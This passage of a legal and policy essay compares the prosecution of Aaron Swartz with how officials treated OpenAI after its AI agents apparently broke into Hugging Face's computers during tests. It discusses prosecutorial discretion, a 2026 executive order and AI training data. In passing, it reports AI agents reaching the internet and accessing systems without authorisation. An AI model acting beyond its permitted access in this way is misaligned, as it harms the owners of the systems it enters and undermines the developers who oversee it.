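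Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Few individuals could meet such a request. A rich company can offer its victim something more useful than a lawsuit, and a victim in the same industry may want to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI would have these advantages even if every official involved were impartial.

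If prosecutors decline to charge OpenAI because Hugging Face did not want a case, Swartz's supporters could fairly ask why JSTOR's wishes counted for so little. No official has publicly given that reason, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, talked about intent instead.

### Prosecutorial discretion

Federal prosecutors decide whom to investigate and what charges, if any, to bring, and courts seldom interfere. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims selective prosecution must show that the government did not prosecute others in a similar position and that it had a discriminatory purpose. A hacker who pointed to OpenAI would probably fail the first requirement, because prosecutors could reply that OpenAI did not mean to break in. Public criticism is therefore a more realistic check on uneven charging than a motion in court.

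The president can also set prosecutors' priorities. On 2 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents reached the internet, Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order names the CFAA and the wire-fraud statute, both of which prosecutors used against Swartz, and a law on identity fraud.

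"Anyone" is broad enough to include an AI laboratory, and Cohen and colleagues warn companies of exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains that the executive order creates no new offences, so the warning seems overstated.

A modern Swartz would have more to fear from the order. Someone who told an AI agent to copy JSTOR's archive and get around any blocks could easily be covered by its wording on "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". By contrast, the order promises AI developers freedom from "overly burdensome regulation" and invites them to show the government their most capable models voluntarily before release. This difference does not prove bias, since most people who use AI to break into computers presumably intend to. But whoever drafted the order seems to have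 been thinking of criminals when writing about break-ins and to have seen the AI laboratories as partners.

Patel's comments at a congressional hearing in September fit that pattern. He said that the FBI should spend its resources on people who create models that go rogue "with the intention to commit a criminal act". This is too narrow a description of the CFAA, because a person can break the law with an ordinary tool, and Swartz's prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had created his download tool for crime. Patel may have been thinking of something else, because he went on to talk about criminals who alter a model that someone else made lawfully. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, was less restrictive and said that the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". But investigators often cannot tell whether someone has violated the law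 until they investigate.

One way to test whether status matters is to imagine that the agents had belonged to a laboratory in China. The elements of the offence would be identical, but American officials would probably suspect espionage and might not accept the laboratory's word that its test had gone wrong. Delangue told CBS that when people at his company think about cyberattacks, they think of nation states and hacker groups, not of "a very prominent, popular American company". Some difference in treatment could be legitimate, because investigators can subpoena an American company's records and question its staff, whereas an indictment may be their only option against a foreign one. No actual case shows whether prosecutors would charge the Chinese laboratory on the same evidence, but if they did, they would be treating nationality as a substitute for proof of intent.

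### Copying for AI training

The security writer Bruce Schneier and J. B. Branch made a related comparison in January 2026, months before the break-ins became public. Their Schneier on Security essay, *AI and the Corporate Capture of Knowledge*, is about the books, articles and artworks that AI companies copy to train their models. They argue that the government threatened Swartz with decades in prison for copying research he wanted to share, while companies that copy far more, and sell products built on what they copy, face slow lawsuits and no criminal charges.

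Comparing Swartz with the AI companies avoids the biggest weakness in the argument about agents, because the companies assemble training data on purpose and cannot say that nobody intended the copying. Their commercial motive also makes them look worse than Swartz.

The legal issues are less alike, however. Prosecutors charged Swartz with fraud and computer offences, not copyright infringement, whereas much of the dispute over AI training is about whether the copying infringes copyright. Schneier and Branch also assume that Swartz meant to publish the articles, which prosecutors would have had to prove.

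The companies have not escaped all consequences. Schneier and Branch cite Anthropic's 2025 settlement over copyrighted books, worth about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. They regard such sums as a cost of doing business for a rich company. That may be true, but Swartz also settled a civil claim, with JSTOR, and prosecutors indicted him anyway. This contrast supports their complaint about unequal treatment better than the size of Anthropic's payment does.

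### Two ways to treat them alike

People who agree that the treatment was unequal may want opposite remedies. Some would charge the companies as prosecutors charged Swartz, while others think nobody should face such charges.

To copy the approach in Swartz's case, prosecutors would charge OpenAI separately for each date and each system, announce the combined maximum sentence, and offer a much shorter one for a guilty plea. This would put little pressure on a company, which cannot go to prison and can pay lawyers for years, but it would work on individual employees, such as the engineers who started the tests. Mondaq notes that due process generally forbids criminal punishment "without proof of some form of personal blameworthiness". An engineer who started one of Anthropic's six runs, believing the machines were offline, had done nothing blameworthy. Threatening such a person with a felony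 trial would repeat what Swartz's supporters condemned.

Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, criticised the decision to prosecute Swartz and said a two-year diversion programme, after which a court would expunge the charges, would have been more suitable. Prosecutors could take the same approach to others who break into a computer without meaning to steal, extort or cause damage, and leave compensation to the civil courts.

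The companies could lose some of what they gained. California's attorney general is asking a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Restraint toward everyone is the better remedy, because convicting OpenAI would not help the next student who faces thirteen felony counts. But restraint would not correct the imbalance in how hard investigators look. To correct it, federal officials would have to demand the companies' internal records as readily as they sought out Swartz's friends and old drafts. They could do this without committing to a prosecution, as the FBI did when it investigated Swartz over the court records he downloaded in 2008.
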